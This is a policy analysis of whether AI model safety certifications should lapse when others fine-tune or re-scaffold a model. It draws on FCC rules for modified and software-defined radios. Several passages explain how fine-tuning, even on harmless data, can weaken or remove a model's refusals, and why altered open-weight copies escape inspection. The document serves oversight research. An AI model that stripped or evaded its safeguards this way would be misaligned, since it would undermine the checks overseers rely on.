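# Should an AI model's safety certification lapse when others fine-tune or re-scaffold it?

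## Certification, AI models and changes after release

A safety certification for an AI model is a finding by an authorised body that the model, as tested, meets stated requirements. Testers examine one version of the model, with particular instructions and software around it. Many people later rely on a version that another company has changed by training it further, connecting it to tools or removing a filter, and the test results may no longer describe what the model does. This raises the question of whether the certification should then end, which regulators already face with other products. US radio rules, for instance, tie a device's approval to the configuration that a laboratory tested, but allow some later changes without a new approval.

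A workable rule needs criteria for which changes to a model end its certification. If every change did, correcting a spelling mistake in the model's instructions would send it back for testing. But if certification survived every change, one company could obtain a certificate for a safe model and another could modify the model to be unsafe and still sell it under that certificate.

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, estimate that thousands of people and organisations modify other developers' models. Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, reportedly hosted over 900,000 of them, many apparently modified versions of earlier ones. The number of organisations using one Microsoft service that lets customers modify models grew from just over 1,000 in early 2023 to more than 18,000 late that year. Further training typically costs less than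 1% of what the original training did. However, Williams and colleagues found verifiable cases of concrete harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because it is hard to prove that the modification was the cause. In early 2025, at least, concern about modified models rested more on experiments than on recorded accidents.

### What a certification asserts

*Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines certification as a third party's attestation that an object, such as a product, process or system, meets stated requirements. Someone tests or inspects the object, reviews the results and decides whether they demonstrate that it meets the requirements. The attestation is a statement issued on the basis of that decision. The third party must be independent of the object's provider and have no interest in the object as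 a user.

A certificate is only as informative as its requirements. A certificate that a model refuses 99 of every 100 requests for help with weapons in a fixed set of test questions is useful, but it gives a pharmacist no reason to trust the model's arithmetic on doses. Every attestation also has a scope, the range of objects or characteristics that it covers, and anything outside the scope is uncertified, however good it may be.

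An outside consultant is not necessarily independent. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, a consultant who works on a company's behalf and under its control is still doing first-party work. Even a fully independent body may produce findings that no one has to take notice of. The definition at the start of this section therefore refers to an "authorised" body, meaning one whose findings have standing under some law, contract or scheme.

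The body that issued a certification may decide to suspend or withdraw it, for example because the product no longer meets the requirements. A certification lapses when it stops covering a product because the product has changed, without anyone having to decide this. With software, a lapse may affect only an altered copy. If a company downloads a certified model and alters it, the company's copy is no longer covered, but the file on the developer's site is unchanged and still certified.

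### Licences, safety reports and liability

Public debate often runs certification together with three other arrangements.

A licence is an authority's permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful, such as releasing a model or selling a drug. A certification is a finding about a product, and it may have no legal effect until a rule or a contract gives it one. The two often go together, since a licensing authority may require a certificate before it grants permission. But a company that loses its licence has to stop the licensed activity, while the consequences of a lapsed certification depend on who was relying on it as evidence, which might be a regulator, a hospital's purchasing department or nobody.

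A developer's own safety report is first-party work. If the developer states in it that the model meets specified requirements, that statement is a declaration in ISO/IEC terms. A report that gives test scores without naming a standard the model had to reach is not even a declaration. Such reports can still be useful, and California has based a law on them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and gives government bodies power to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks. An official who checks such a disclosure is mostly comparing a company with its own account of itself, which is valuable but differs from finding that a model meets a requirement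 set by someone else.

Liability applies after harm has occurred, when a court decides who must pay for an injury. The court can do so whether or not anyone certified the product, and a certificate does not settle the matter in advance. ISO/IEC note that the assurance in an attestation provides no legal guarantee by itself. The advantage of liability is that nobody has to predict which changes will be dangerous. However, it prevents harm only by giving companies a reason to be careful, and a small firm that could never pay for the harm it might cause has less reason than a large one.

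### What people change when they change a model

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it responds to a given text. Training sets the weights by adjusting them slightly, over and over, so that the model gets better at predicting its training data. Developers measure that data in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

Fine-tuning is further training that changes a released model's weights, usually with far less data than the first round. A developer might fine-tune a model on legal documents so that it writes like a lawyer, or on examples of polite refusals so that it turns down dangerous requests. Much of the safety behaviour that testers measure comes from the original developer's fine-tuning of this second kind, so someone else's fine-tuning can weaken it.

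A scaffold is the software around a model: its prompts, tools and memory, the loops that feed its answers back to it, and any other AI agents it works with. A new scaffold doesn't change the model's weights, but it can change what the system does. For example, the same model that answers questions in a chat window can send emails or run code inside another program.

A downstream developer is a party that modifies another's model by fine-tuning, scaffolding or other means. Someone who uses a model without modifying it is only a user. Williams and colleagues intentionally define the term broadly and expect regulators to narrow it. Their definition covers individuals, academics, start-ups, multinationals and people who mean harm, and their examples of modification include rewording a prompt. A certification rule would also need a narrower definition, or it would apply to anyone who has typed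 custom instructions into a model's settings.

Much besides the weights affects behaviour, so testers are best thought of as examining a configuration, meaning everything that was fixed when they tested the product. For an AI system, this includes the weights, the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before a user's first message), the tools, the filters that block certain requests or answers, and settings such as how much randomness goes into each reply.

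### Open-weight and hosted models

How a developer releases a model affects who can change it and who would notice. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Its developer cannot recall the copies and usually will not know what happens to them. A hosted model stays on its provider's computers, and customers send it text and receive replies over the internet. They can write their own system prompt and build their own scaffold. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model on their own data without giving them the weights.

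Hosted models are probably easier for the provider to oversee, but the customer may be in a worse position. Williams and colleagues point out that a downstream developer that holds the weights may be better equipped to find and repair the risks it has introduced than one that fine-tuned through a provider's service and can see only the model's outputs.

The provider of a hosted model can also change it, by swapping in newly trained weights under the same product name, rewriting the system prompt, loosening a filter or adding a tool. A customer's software keeps sending requests to the same address and may get no indication of the change. A clinic that tested such a service carefully in March could be using a different system in April without changing its own code. Williams and colleagues leave these changes aside in a footnote, which is reasonable because their subject is the people whom rules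 on original developers would miss. A certification scheme would have to cover provider changes too, because test results describe a particular configuration and go out of date whoever changes it.

### What exists in December 2026

No general safety certification for AI models is in force in the United States. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 on AI innovation and security favours voluntary arrangements. The law firm Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements for AI models. In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, the most capable ones, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had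 not released the text. The text was still unreleased in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed several unknowns, including which models the framework covers.

Critics say "voluntary" is the wrong word. The Center for American Progress makes this case in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, and an episode from June gives it some support. OpenAI confirmed that month that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted (RANE, *From Laissez Faire to Licensing*, 2026). OpenAI added that this should not become the long-term default. This arrangement resembles a licence more than a certification, because outsiders have no published requirements against which to compare a model.

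*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have each agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. The pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors who might check them. If the auditors are independent enough, their work could come close to certification in the ISO/IEC sense, though they would be using standards that the companies wrote.

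*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before Congress, none of which is law. All three would establish an evaluation regime and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before deployment. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

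The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to supply documentation and, for models that pose systemic risk, to carry out evaluations and keep the model secure. It has a separate conformity assessment for high-risk AI systems, meaning systems for certain sensitive uses. Providers assess many of these systems themselves, which in ISO/IEC terms leads to a declaration, not a certification.

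### A hospital's model

In a hypothetical case, a developer releases an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. An authorised body tests the model as a chat assistant, with the developer's system prompt and filter but no tools. The body then certifies that the model meets a set of requirements for refusing dangerous requests.

A company that sells software to hospitals downloads the weights. It fine-tunes the model on 10 million tokens of clinical notes so that the model can follow doctors' abbreviations. It then builds a scaffold that lets the model read patients' records and draft prescriptions for a doctor to sign. The company is the downstream developer, and a hospital that buys the product without modifying it is a user.

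The notes used for fine-tuning contain one token for every 1.5 million in the original training data. A common rule of thumb puts training at six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, which gives about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations for the original training and 4.2 × 10¹⁸ for a single pass through the notes. But the amount of computation may be a poor guide to how much fine-tuning changes a model. Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets unintentionally degraded models' safety behaviour. The second step, which involves no training, brings the model within reach of a patient.

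Fine-tuning can make a certificate's findings false, because the model may no longer refuse requests that it refused in the test. Scaffolding may leave the findings true but lead to failures that the certification didn't cover. For example, the model may still refuse to discuss weapons, as the certificate states, but draft a prescription for ten times the right dose, an error that the requirements didn't mention and the testers didn't try to produce.

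## How the FCC ties approval to a tested configuration

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that regulates radio, has dealt with changes to tested products for decades. A badly built transmitter can drown out other people's signals or expose its user to too much radio energy, so companies need an authorisation before selling most devices that transmit. For most later changes to a device, the rules are more lenient than the common shorthand "modification voids authorisation" suggests, but they have recently become much stricter for a few companies.

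### From a tested sample to a grant

Certification is the more demanding of two routes to authorisation. A company sends test data on a sample of its device to a certification body, a private organisation recognised by the FCC. If the device meets the FCC's requirements, the body issues a grant of certification, and the company becomes the "grantee". The FCC used to issue some grants itself, but its *Authorization of Radiofrequency Equipment* (2015) left all of them to the certification bodies. In the other route, a Supplier's Declaration of Conformity, the company itself declares that the device meets the requirements and files no application.

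Under section 2.907 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2015), a certification covers every unit the grantee later markets that is identical to the tested sample, apart from permissive changes and other variations the FCC allows. Section 2.908 (2002) treats units as identical if they differ only by the ordinary variation of mass production. Section 2.931 (2014) requires the design data the grantee filed to still describe what it is producing, within a similar tolerance.

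A radio certification lapses for any unit that differs from the tested sample by more than production variation, unless the rules permit the difference, because the grant doesn't cover that unit. Revocation is a separate and more cumbersome procedure. The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026) explains that in most cases the agency must follow the process for revoking a radio station's licence, which requires a hearing unless the holder waives it.

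### Which changes need a new grant

Section 2.932, which FindLaw reproduces as it stood in January 2025, sets the general rule that a company must file a new application whenever it changes the design, circuitry or construction of an authorised device. For certified devices, this rule matters less than the exceptions in section 2.1043 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Changes in certificated equipment*.

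A device needs a new grant after any change to the circuits that set and stabilise the frequency, the stages that multiply it, the basic modulator (the circuit that puts information onto the radio wave), or the device's maximum power or field strength rating. This applies even if nobody has shown that the change does harm. For example, a company needs a new grant if it raises a transmitter's rated power from a tenth of the legal limit to a fifth. This is presumably because so many other measurements depend on these features that testers would have to start again anyway.

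The grantee must state in its new application whether it will make the change in all units, including those already produced, or only in later ones. It may not market the modified device until it has the new grant.

Other changes can be "permissive", meaning the existing grant still covers the device. A Class I change does not degrade any of the characteristics that the manufacturer reported when it applied for certification, and the grantee can make it without filing anything. A Class II change degrades the reported performance, but the device still meets the minimum requirements. The grantee must file test results for the affected characteristics and may not market the modified device until it receives an acknowledgement that the change is acceptable. Class III covers certain software changes to software-defined radios. No permissive change may alter the identification code that links the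 device to its grant.

The test for degradation compares the modified device with the company's own earlier results, so a device can get worse and still be legal. *Permissive Change Policies*, guidance that the FCC's laboratory issued in 2008, allows spurious emissions, the signals a transmitter leaks outside its intended channel, to rise by up to 3 decibels before the rise counts as degradation. That is roughly a doubling of power, and the emissions must still stay within the limit.

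Suppose the limit is 100 units of power and a company originally reported 40. A redesign that raises the figure to 75 is a Class I change, a rise to 90 is Class II, and a rise to 110 breaks the rules. If the company had originally reported 20, a rise to 75 would already be Class II. A manufacturer that reported a low figure therefore has less room for Class I changes than one that reported a figure closer to the limit. These details may have changed since 2008, because the FCC reissued its guidance in October 2015, as the testing company Element notes in *FCC Permissive Change Policy*.

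A company doesn't have to file anything for a Class I change, but it often has to measure the modified device before it knows that the change is Class I. For portable devices, the FCC guidance warns that minor changes to metal parts may have a relatively large effect on how much radio energy the user's body absorbs. A phone maker that alters a key metal part therefore has to evaluate absorption again before it can tell which class applies.

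The FCC has also classified a few changes in advance. For example, a radio station may connect a certified stereo unit to a certified AM transmitter as a Class I change if it follows the manufacturer's instructions and its measurements show that the combination meets the emission limit.

### A router with three changes

Suppose a company holds an FCC grant for a home Wi-Fi router with a rated maximum output of 200 milliwatts. The company had it tested with an antenna whose gain is 3 decibels. Gain measures how strongly an antenna concentrates power in its best direction. At 3 decibels, the signal in that direction is about twice as strong as it would be from an antenna that radiates equally in all directions, so it matches the signal from a 400-milliwatt transmitter with no gain.

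The company first redesigns the plastic case. Under the 2008 guidance, minor changes to an enclosure are permissive if the device's basic function and intended use stay the same. If measurements show no degradation, this is a Class I change and the company can start selling routers in the new case immediately. If the new case lets out much more stray radiation, but still less than the limit, the change is Class II.

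Next, the company fits an antenna with a gain of 6 decibels. This doubles the signal in the best direction again, to the equivalent of 800 milliwatts. Under the guidance, any higher-gain antenna is a Class II change, so the company must file test results and wait. It could generally have avoided this by choosing an antenna of the same type with similar characteristics and no higher gain. *Guidelines for Replacing Antennas*, which cites a later version of the guidance, also puts equivalent antennas in Class I.

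Now suppose the company keeps the old antenna and instead raises the transmitter's rated output to 400 milliwatts. The signal in the best direction is again equivalent to 800 milliwatts, but the company needs a new grant because it has raised a maximum power rating.

The rules therefore treat two changes differently even though both have the same effect on signal strength in front of the router. The distinction has some physical basis, since a more powerful transmitter strengthens the signal in every direction, while a higher-gain antenna strengthens it in some directions and weakens it in others. It is also practical, because a company can tell without testing that it is raising a power rating, but may need a laboratory to tell a Class I change from a Class II change.

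If the company makes all these changes in one redesign, the guidance requires it to consider them together, and the power increase means the whole redesign needs a new grant.

### Changes by someone other than the grantee

Section 2.1043 generally allows only the grantee to make Class I and Class II changes. For some equipment, another party may make a Class II change if it supplies the test results itself, but nobody may operate the modified equipment under the authorisation until the acknowledgement arrives. This exception excludes equipment under part 15 of the FCC's rules, which covers unlicensed devices such as the router, so a shop could not use it to fit the 6-decibel antenna and resell the router. The shop could fit an equivalent antenna, because the 2008 guidance lets any party substitute one and then use or market the device.

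Section 2.909, *Responsible party*, in the Code of Federal Regulations makes the grantee responsible for a certified device's compliance. Anyone else who modifies the device without working under the grantee's authority becomes responsible for the modified product. If they do not obtain a new authorisation, they must label the product with who modified it and how to contact them.

The FCC introduced this arrangement in 1997. Its *Marketing and Equipment Authorizations* (1997) describes the earlier rule, which made the vendor, manufacturer or importer responsible for a modified device. The FCC first proposed that modifiers keep records of their changes relative to the original design drawings. AT&T, supported by IBM and others, asked it not to make modifiers obtain those drawings, and the FCC agreed. Modifiers have to keep only a record of what they changed and test results showing that the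 device still complies. The agency answered the concern that this would burden small firms by saying that nobody has to modify a radio, so a firm that does so must expect the benefits to exceed the costs.

Section 2.1043 still applies to a device that carries the label, so a shop that doubles the router's rated power needs a new grant. The label's purpose is less clear when the device is certified and the change is small, since section 2.1043 allows outsiders few permissive changes. The label probably matters most for equipment marketed under a supplier's declaration, where the modifier becomes the new responsible party.

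Manufacturers also sell certified, self-contained radios, called modular transmitters, that other companies build unaltered into computers and other devices. According to the FCC's summary of its rules in the Federal Register (2025), the finished product needs no further authorisation if it meets the terms of the module's authorisation. Some modules have only limited approval, and the 2008 guidance allows specific host products to be added through a Class II change. Building a module into a new product is probably the closest radio equivalent to putting an AI model in a new scaffold. The module's certification remains valid in a product that the original testers never saw because it came with conditions that the product must meet.

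Licensed radio amateurs have the most freedom, since they may modify certified amateur equipment without regard to the classes of permissive change. The person making the modification must hold the class of amateur licence that the equipment requires, and the equipment must be for use at a licensed amateur station. The station's licensee is responsible for ensuring that the modified equipment still meets the technical standards for amateur radio. Manufacturers that modify the same equipment must follow the ordinary rules, as must amateurs who modify equipment that is not at a particular licensed station. Here the FCC relies on its control over who may operate a station, which makes control over each device less important.

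### What the warning in the manual means

The slogan resembles a warning in the manuals of routers, computers and many other electronic products. Section 15.21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which dates from 1989, requires manuals to include a warning that changing the device without the express approval of whoever is responsible for its compliance "could void the user's authority to operate the equipment".

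Section 15.21 sets out what manuals must contain. It does not forbid modifications, void a user's authority to operate a device, or list the changes that would do so. Users have to look in the other rules for the effect of a particular change. Some changes do not affect the user's authority, so the word "could" is accurate. For instance, the router's owner can fit an equivalent antenna without a new authorisation.

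A user who modifies a device risks losing only the authority to operate that device. The manufacturer holds the certification, which still covers every other unit that matches the tested sample. If someone rewires a router at home, the neighbours can keep using the same model.

The approval mentioned in the warning comes from the party responsible for compliance, normally the grantee for a certified device, rather than from the FCC. But a manufacturer's own changes must be permissive changes or have a new grant, and it can hardly authorise a customer to make changes that it may not make itself.

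The warning also leaves out the difference between using a device and selling it. For example, Part 15 devices often have an unusual antenna connector so that people can't easily attach an unapproved antenna. Under the 2008 guidance, an operator may replace this connector with a standard one but may no longer market the device.

The user may therefore lose the right to operate a unit after an unapproved modification. Whether the unit is still certified depends on what changed and who changed it.

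### Stricter rules for companies on the Covered List

In the past year the FCC has stopped allowing any permissive changes for some companies and for products on its Covered List, which covers equipment and services that Congress or certain other government bodies have found to pose an unacceptable risk to national security. Until late 2025 the list identified equipment by its producer, such as Huawei, ZTE or Hikvision. The FCC then began to add whole categories of foreign-made equipment, starting with drones in December 2025 and routers in March 2026. It had also added foreign-made power inverters by August, according to an FCC notice (2026).

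According to a summary in the Federal Register, an order the FCC adopted in October 2025 bars any permissive change to covered equipment, and any change that would turn other equipment into covered equipment. The ban includes Class I changes, which nobody reviews. Congress had told the FCC in the Secure Equipment Act of 2021 to stop approving covered equipment, and the FCC reasoned that Class I changes count as approved because its rules approve them in advance.

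The ban took effect on 26 December 2025. A security update can count as a permissive change, so when foreign-made routers joined the list, the ban would have blocked updates to routers the FCC had already authorised. The agency's engineering office had waived the ban for drone updates in January, and it did the same for routers on the day they were listed. In May it extended both waivers to January 2029 and widened them to cover Class II software updates. It has also granted one-year waivers for limited hardware changes to consumer routers, because manufacturers could not get some parts. If the company in the example builds its router abroad and has no special approval from the government, it now needs a waiver even to change the plastic case.

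Under the FCC's July 2026 order, a company named on the Covered List must apply for a new certification whenever it changes a device, however small the change and even if the device is not covered equipment. If the device is covered, this amounts to a ban on changes, because the FCC may not authorise covered equipment. The requirement does not apply to companies that merely make routers or drones abroad. The FCC also exempts an unlisted company that modifies a listed company's equipment, as long as the result does not count as the listed company's product. The rule's wording is less clear about this exemption, since it prohibits permissive changes to any equipment that a listed company produced. The order set these rules to take effect 30 days after publication in the Federal Register.

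Supporters and opponents of these restrictions both appealed to security. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, argued that full recertification was necessary to prevent tampering after authorisation. DJI, a drone manufacturer, objected that the proposed ban on changes could block safety and data-protection updates and so make drones less safe. The FCC kept the restrictions but dealt with DJI's concern through waivers, which it now proposes to make permanent. In doing so, it comes close to conceding that a ban on all software changes also blocks repairs.

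The agency has been more cautious about devices that people already own. The October order gave it a procedure for stopping the import and sale of covered equipment it had already authorised, while letting owners keep using what they have. *Mind the Gap* (Goldberg and Craig, 2026) reports that the FCC proposed in April to apply this procedure to certain equipment from before 2022.

These rules are stricter when the FCC trusts whoever makes the change less. An ordinary manufacturer can give its router a new case without telling anyone, a listed company would need a new certification for the same case, and a licensed amateur may rebuild the inside of a transmitter. This difference can be justified because a Class I change depends on the manufacturer's own judgement that nothing has got worse, and nobody checks that judgement beforehand. A certification scheme that let AI developers decide whether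 a change was minor would depend on their honesty and competence in the same way.

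## Reprogrammable radios and how model weights differ from hardware

By 2000, manufacturers were developing radios whose frequency and power were set by software instead of circuitry. A company could alter such a radio after selling it without touching the hardware, but the FCC had written its rules on changes on the assumption that someone would have to rebuild the circuits. The FCC's solution is a useful precedent for AI models, although models lack several features that made it workable for radios.

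### The 2001 rules for software radios

Under the old rules, a company needed a new grant to change a radio's frequency, power or modulation, and the grant came with a new identification number. The manufacturer might then have to recall radios already in use just to relabel them, as the FCC notes in *Software Defined Radios* (2001). The agency asked for comments in March 2000, proposed new rules that December and adopted them in September 2001.

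FCC rules define a software-defined radio as one in which new software alone can alter the frequency range, modulation type or maximum output power. The FCC created the Class III permissive change for these radios. The grantee files a description of the new software and test results showing that the radio still meets the rules, including those on human exposure to radio energy. The grantee may not load the software into any radio until it receives an acknowledgement that the change is acceptable. The radio keeps its identification number.

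The company that wants to raise its router's rated output from 200 to 400 milliwatts needs a new grant if it has to change the hardware. If new software is enough, and the company declared the router a software-defined radio in its original application, it can file a Class III change instead. But if it has already fitted the 6-decibel antenna as a Class II change, it can't use Class III and needs a new grant. The FCC was concerned that it would otherwise be unclear which combinations of hardware and software it had approved, and that changes made at different times could have unknown effects together.

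AirNet, a company that commented, doubted that Class III would save much work, because the testing seemed the same as for an original certification. The FCC replied in its full order, *Authorization and Use of Software Defined Radios* (2001), that manufacturers would no longer have to supply photographs, circuit diagrams and much else, and that permissive changes were processed faster than new applications. Nortel wanted manufacturers to approve their own software changes. The FCC refused because the technology was new, and it generally allowed self-approval only once it had some assurance that manufacturers could and did comply.

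Anyone may change software without filing anything if the software does not affect a radio's emissions, as with the FCC's example of a web browser on a wireless device. The exemption depends on what the software does to the signal, so a change that increases stray emissions needs at least a Class III filing even if its author meant only to improve the menus.

In 2003, Class III covered changes to frequency, modulation, power and field strength. The FCC later widened it, and the version now in the Code of Federal Regulations also covers software that changes "the circumstances under which the transmitter operates" in accordance with the rules. This could matter for a router that has to check for radar before it uses certain channels, since new software might alter the check without changing the power or frequency range.

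### Outside developers and testing

Only the grantee may make a Class III change. Intel objected that the real benefit would come from thousands of independent developers. Motorola saw problems with letting outsiders make changes, for example if the manufacturer changed the hardware and another company changed the software at different times. AI developers face a similar difficulty when a provider updates a model that a customer has already built on.

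The FCC sided with Motorola because it wanted no doubt about who was responsible for a radio. Outsiders could still file on the grantee's behalf, with its permission, and the grantee would remain responsible. Or they could obtain their own certification and identification number and take over responsibility. The FCC let software radios show the number on a screen, so that changing it didn't require replacing a physical label.

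The FCC required a test with each software application under which the radio would operate, because it had tentatively concluded that nobody could yet predict a radio's emissions from its hardware or its software alone. Vanu, a software radio company, argued that this could be burdensome and that only the software controlling the transmitter needed testing. The FCC did not adopt this narrower test, but it required tests of several applications together only if the radio could transmit several signals at once. It set no limit on the number of approved combinations because it did not expect very many.

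The agency also decided against routinely collecting the software. Reviewing code would take its staff a long time and would not necessarily show whether a radio complied, whereas measuring the signal would.

### The dispute over router firmware

These rules would achieve little if users could load unapproved radio software. The FCC therefore required manufacturers to ensure that a software-defined radio would accept only approved software and would not operate outside its approved limits. Manufacturers could choose how to do this but had to describe their method when applying for certification. Cingular, a mobile phone company, wanted each authorisation to depend on the chosen method continuing to work, but the FCC did not put that condition in the rule. Radio World reported that Vanu won certification for a cellular base station after showing that its software had sufficient controls against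 unapproved modification.

Read literally, the requirement conflicted with the freedom to change other software, because it kept out all unapproved software, even a web browser, which the FCC said anyone could install. In its December 2000 Federal Register proposal, the agency had asked whether the requirement could impede legitimate outside developers. The simplest way for a manufacturer to comply was probably to lock all the software.

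This became a public dispute after Wi-Fi devices in the 5 GHz band began interfering with weather radar at airports. CommLawBlog's *Marketing Wi-Fi Gear with Changeable Country Code Draws $200,000 Penalty* (2016) attributes at least some of the interference to devices that people had illegally modified to avoid checking for radar. In 2014 the FCC required manufacturers to secure the software of all devices in the affected family of 5 GHz bands. In March 2015 guidance quoted by the prpl Foundation (2015), it told manufacturers to describe how they prevented "the installation of third-party firmware such as DD-WRT". DD-WRT is a free replacement for the firmware, or built-in software, on many routers. The FCC was also proposing to extend the security requirements to more kinds of devices.

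Thousands of people sent comments, and many worried that manufacturers would block all outside firmware. EFF, a digital rights organisation, argued that free firmware was often more secure than the manufacturer's own because volunteers kept fixing it. The Software Freedom Law Center's *SFLC Files Comment with FCC Arguing Against Overbroad Rules* (2015) challenged the FCC's legal authority over software that neither affects a transmitter's operation nor creates interference. The developers of DD-WRT and OpenWrt, another free firmware project, submitted a milder joint comment, which the Open Source Initiative's *OSI Joins Comment to FCC on ET Docket No. 15-170* (2015) reproduces. They accepted the need to protect the radio spectrum but asked the FCC to balance it against experimentation and users' ability to improve their devices.

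The FCC replied that it had never intended a general ban. It wanted manufacturers to block only modifications that would take a radio outside its approved limits, and in November 2015 it rewrote the guidance to make this clear. EFF welcomed the revision. The FCC still required manufacturers to secure the radio, and it did not amend its rule on permissive changes again until 2023.

But the new guidance permitted manufacturers to accept outside firmware and did not require it, so some could still find it easier to refuse. In August 2016 the router manufacturer TP-Link agreed to pay $200,000 for selling routers with a setting that let users exceed the approved power on certain channels. According to CommLawBlog, TP-Link had fixed this by blocking every software change, including security improvements. In the settlement, it promised to work with outside developers and chip manufacturers so that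 customers could install other firmware while the radio's limits stayed locked.

EFF called this a win for the open-source community, but the promise bound only TP-Link. CommLawBlog pointed out that no FCC rule required routers to accept outside firmware, and its lawyers could not recall another settlement term of this kind that rested on a policy without a specific rule behind it. The promise may also have concerned a different radio band from the violation. Techdirt's *FCC Demands TP-Link Support Open Source Third-Party Firmware On Its Routers* (2016) places the excess power in the 2.4 GHz band and the firmware promise in the 5 GHz band, whereas CommLawBlog describes the offending routers as 5 GHz units.

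### Radios and models compared

An approval is easier to tie to a tested configuration when the product has the features listed below. Radio hardware has most of them, but open-weight models have very few.

| Feature | Radio hardware | Radio software | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short list of measurable limits | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Known link between part and effect | Mostly | Partly | Not for weights | Not for weights |
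| Changes confined to one part | Often | If radio code is separate | Tools and filters only | Tools and filters only |
| Cost to each modification | Yes | Small once someone has written the code | Small | Small, and copies are nearly free |
| Physical unit to inspect | Yes | Yes | Only with the provider's cooperation | Often none that an inspector can find |
| Maker who can lock it | Partly | Yes, imperfectly | Yes, against customers | No |

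A radio interferes with other equipment through its emissions, so a few measurements of frequency, power, stray signals and human exposure cover most of what the FCC cares about, whichever part of the device is at fault. A certification body could also write a short list of measurable requirements for a language model, but that list would leave out more of the possible harm than a radio's does. The hospital's model, for example, could pass every refusal test and still draft a dangerous prescription.

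Engineers also know which circuits set a radio's frequency, so the FCC can name in advance the circuits that require a new grant if changed. Their knowledge has gaps, so each combination of hardware and software still needs testing. Researchers understand much less about what a model's weights do. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts most or all of a model's billions of weights by small amounts, and researchers cannot reliably tell from the new values what the model will do. The effects of changing the scaffolding are sometimes more obvious. If a company removes a system's only tool for sending emails, the system can no longer send them.

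The FCC dealt with unpredictability by having every combination tested, which was practical because it expected few of them. Suppose 20 companies fine-tune the same certified AI model and each sells it in five different scaffolds. That would require 100 tests, or 1,200 a year if every company updates its model monthly. The FCC also saw no reason to think that one compliant application would disrupt another unless both transmitted at once. AI tools are less independent. A tool that reads patients' records and another that sends emails could leak the records together, even if neither could alone.

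Separating the parts of a model doesn't necessarily separate their effects. Some fine-tuning methods leave the original weights alone and store the changes in a small extra file, much as a browser can be installed beside radio software. But the system uses this file whenever it produces an answer, so training on doctors' abbreviations could affect how the model responds to a question about weapons. Filters and tools are easier to isolate, because a developer can replace either without altering the weights.

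Hardware modifications are hard to spread because someone who wants to rewire a thousand routers has to open each one. Radio software removes most of that work, since one person can write new firmware and thousands can install it, although each of them still needs a compatible device. A modified open-weight model spreads even more easily. Once someone has trained away its refusals and published the result, other people need only download it and find a computer that can run it. By contrast, a customer's fine-tuned version of a hosted model normally stays on the provider's computers.

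An FCC investigator can buy a router, read its label and measure its signal. Other people may also notice an illegal transmitter, as they did when Wi-Fi devices disturbed airport radar. With a hosted model, an outsider sees only the replies and needs the provider's help to find out which weights produced them. Anyone can examine the published file of an open-weight model, but a company that runs an altered copy on its own computers emits no signal that an inspector could detect.

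The developer of an open-weight model also cannot lock it as the FCC expects manufacturers to lock their radios. The developer's licence may forbid certain changes, but people who have the weights can make them anyway.

### Where models are easier to control

On two of these points, some models are better suited to certification than radios. Anyone with a model's file can compute its hash, a short code that in practice changes if even one weight does. Hardware has no identifier this exact, so the FCC has to tolerate production variation. The company Clearwire raised the idea of identifying software this way in the 2001 proceeding, when it suggested that applicants file either their radio software or unique identifying information for it.

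The precision of a hash can also be unhelpful. Fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals changes the hash, but so does converting the weights to another number format, even if the model behaves almost exactly as before. A certification that lapsed whenever the hash changed would treat both changes alike. It would also not lapse when someone added a tool or changed the system prompt, because neither alters the weights.

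Hosted models have the second advantage, which is stronger protection against modification than any router has. A router's owner has the device at home and can spend months looking for a way past its protections, while a hosted model's customer never receives the weights and can change only what the provider allows. The provider can also restore the certified version for every customer at once. TP-Link could stop selling the offending routers, but many of those it had already sold were presumably still in people's homes.

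This lock does not stop the provider from replacing the weights. A rule modelled on Class III could bar the provider from deploying new weights until a certification body has accepted the test results. The rule would bind an identifiable company that controls what its computers load.

The FCC lets outsiders certify a modified radio under their own identification number, which is the closer precedent for open-weight models. Under a similar rule, a downstream developer would have to get its altered copy certified. But a radio manufacturer can at least try to stop people from loading unapproved software. With open weights, the scheme would depend on downstream developers seeking certification voluntarily, or on customers refusing to buy a model without its own certificate.

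## How fine-tuning changes a model's tested safety

Fine-tuning often makes a model more willing to answer dangerous requests, even when the new training data is harmless. The drop in safety can be large or barely measurable, and some fine-tuned models are safer than the originals. A downstream developer usually has to test its own version to find out which has happened.

Fine-tuning can make a certificate's findings outdated in three ways. It can weaken safeguards, so that the model answers requests it used to refuse. It can add capabilities that make the model more useful to someone who means harm. It can also change behaviour that has no obvious connection to the fine-tuning data. Most of the research concerns lost safeguards, probably because refusals are easy to count.

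### Why a little training can undo refusals

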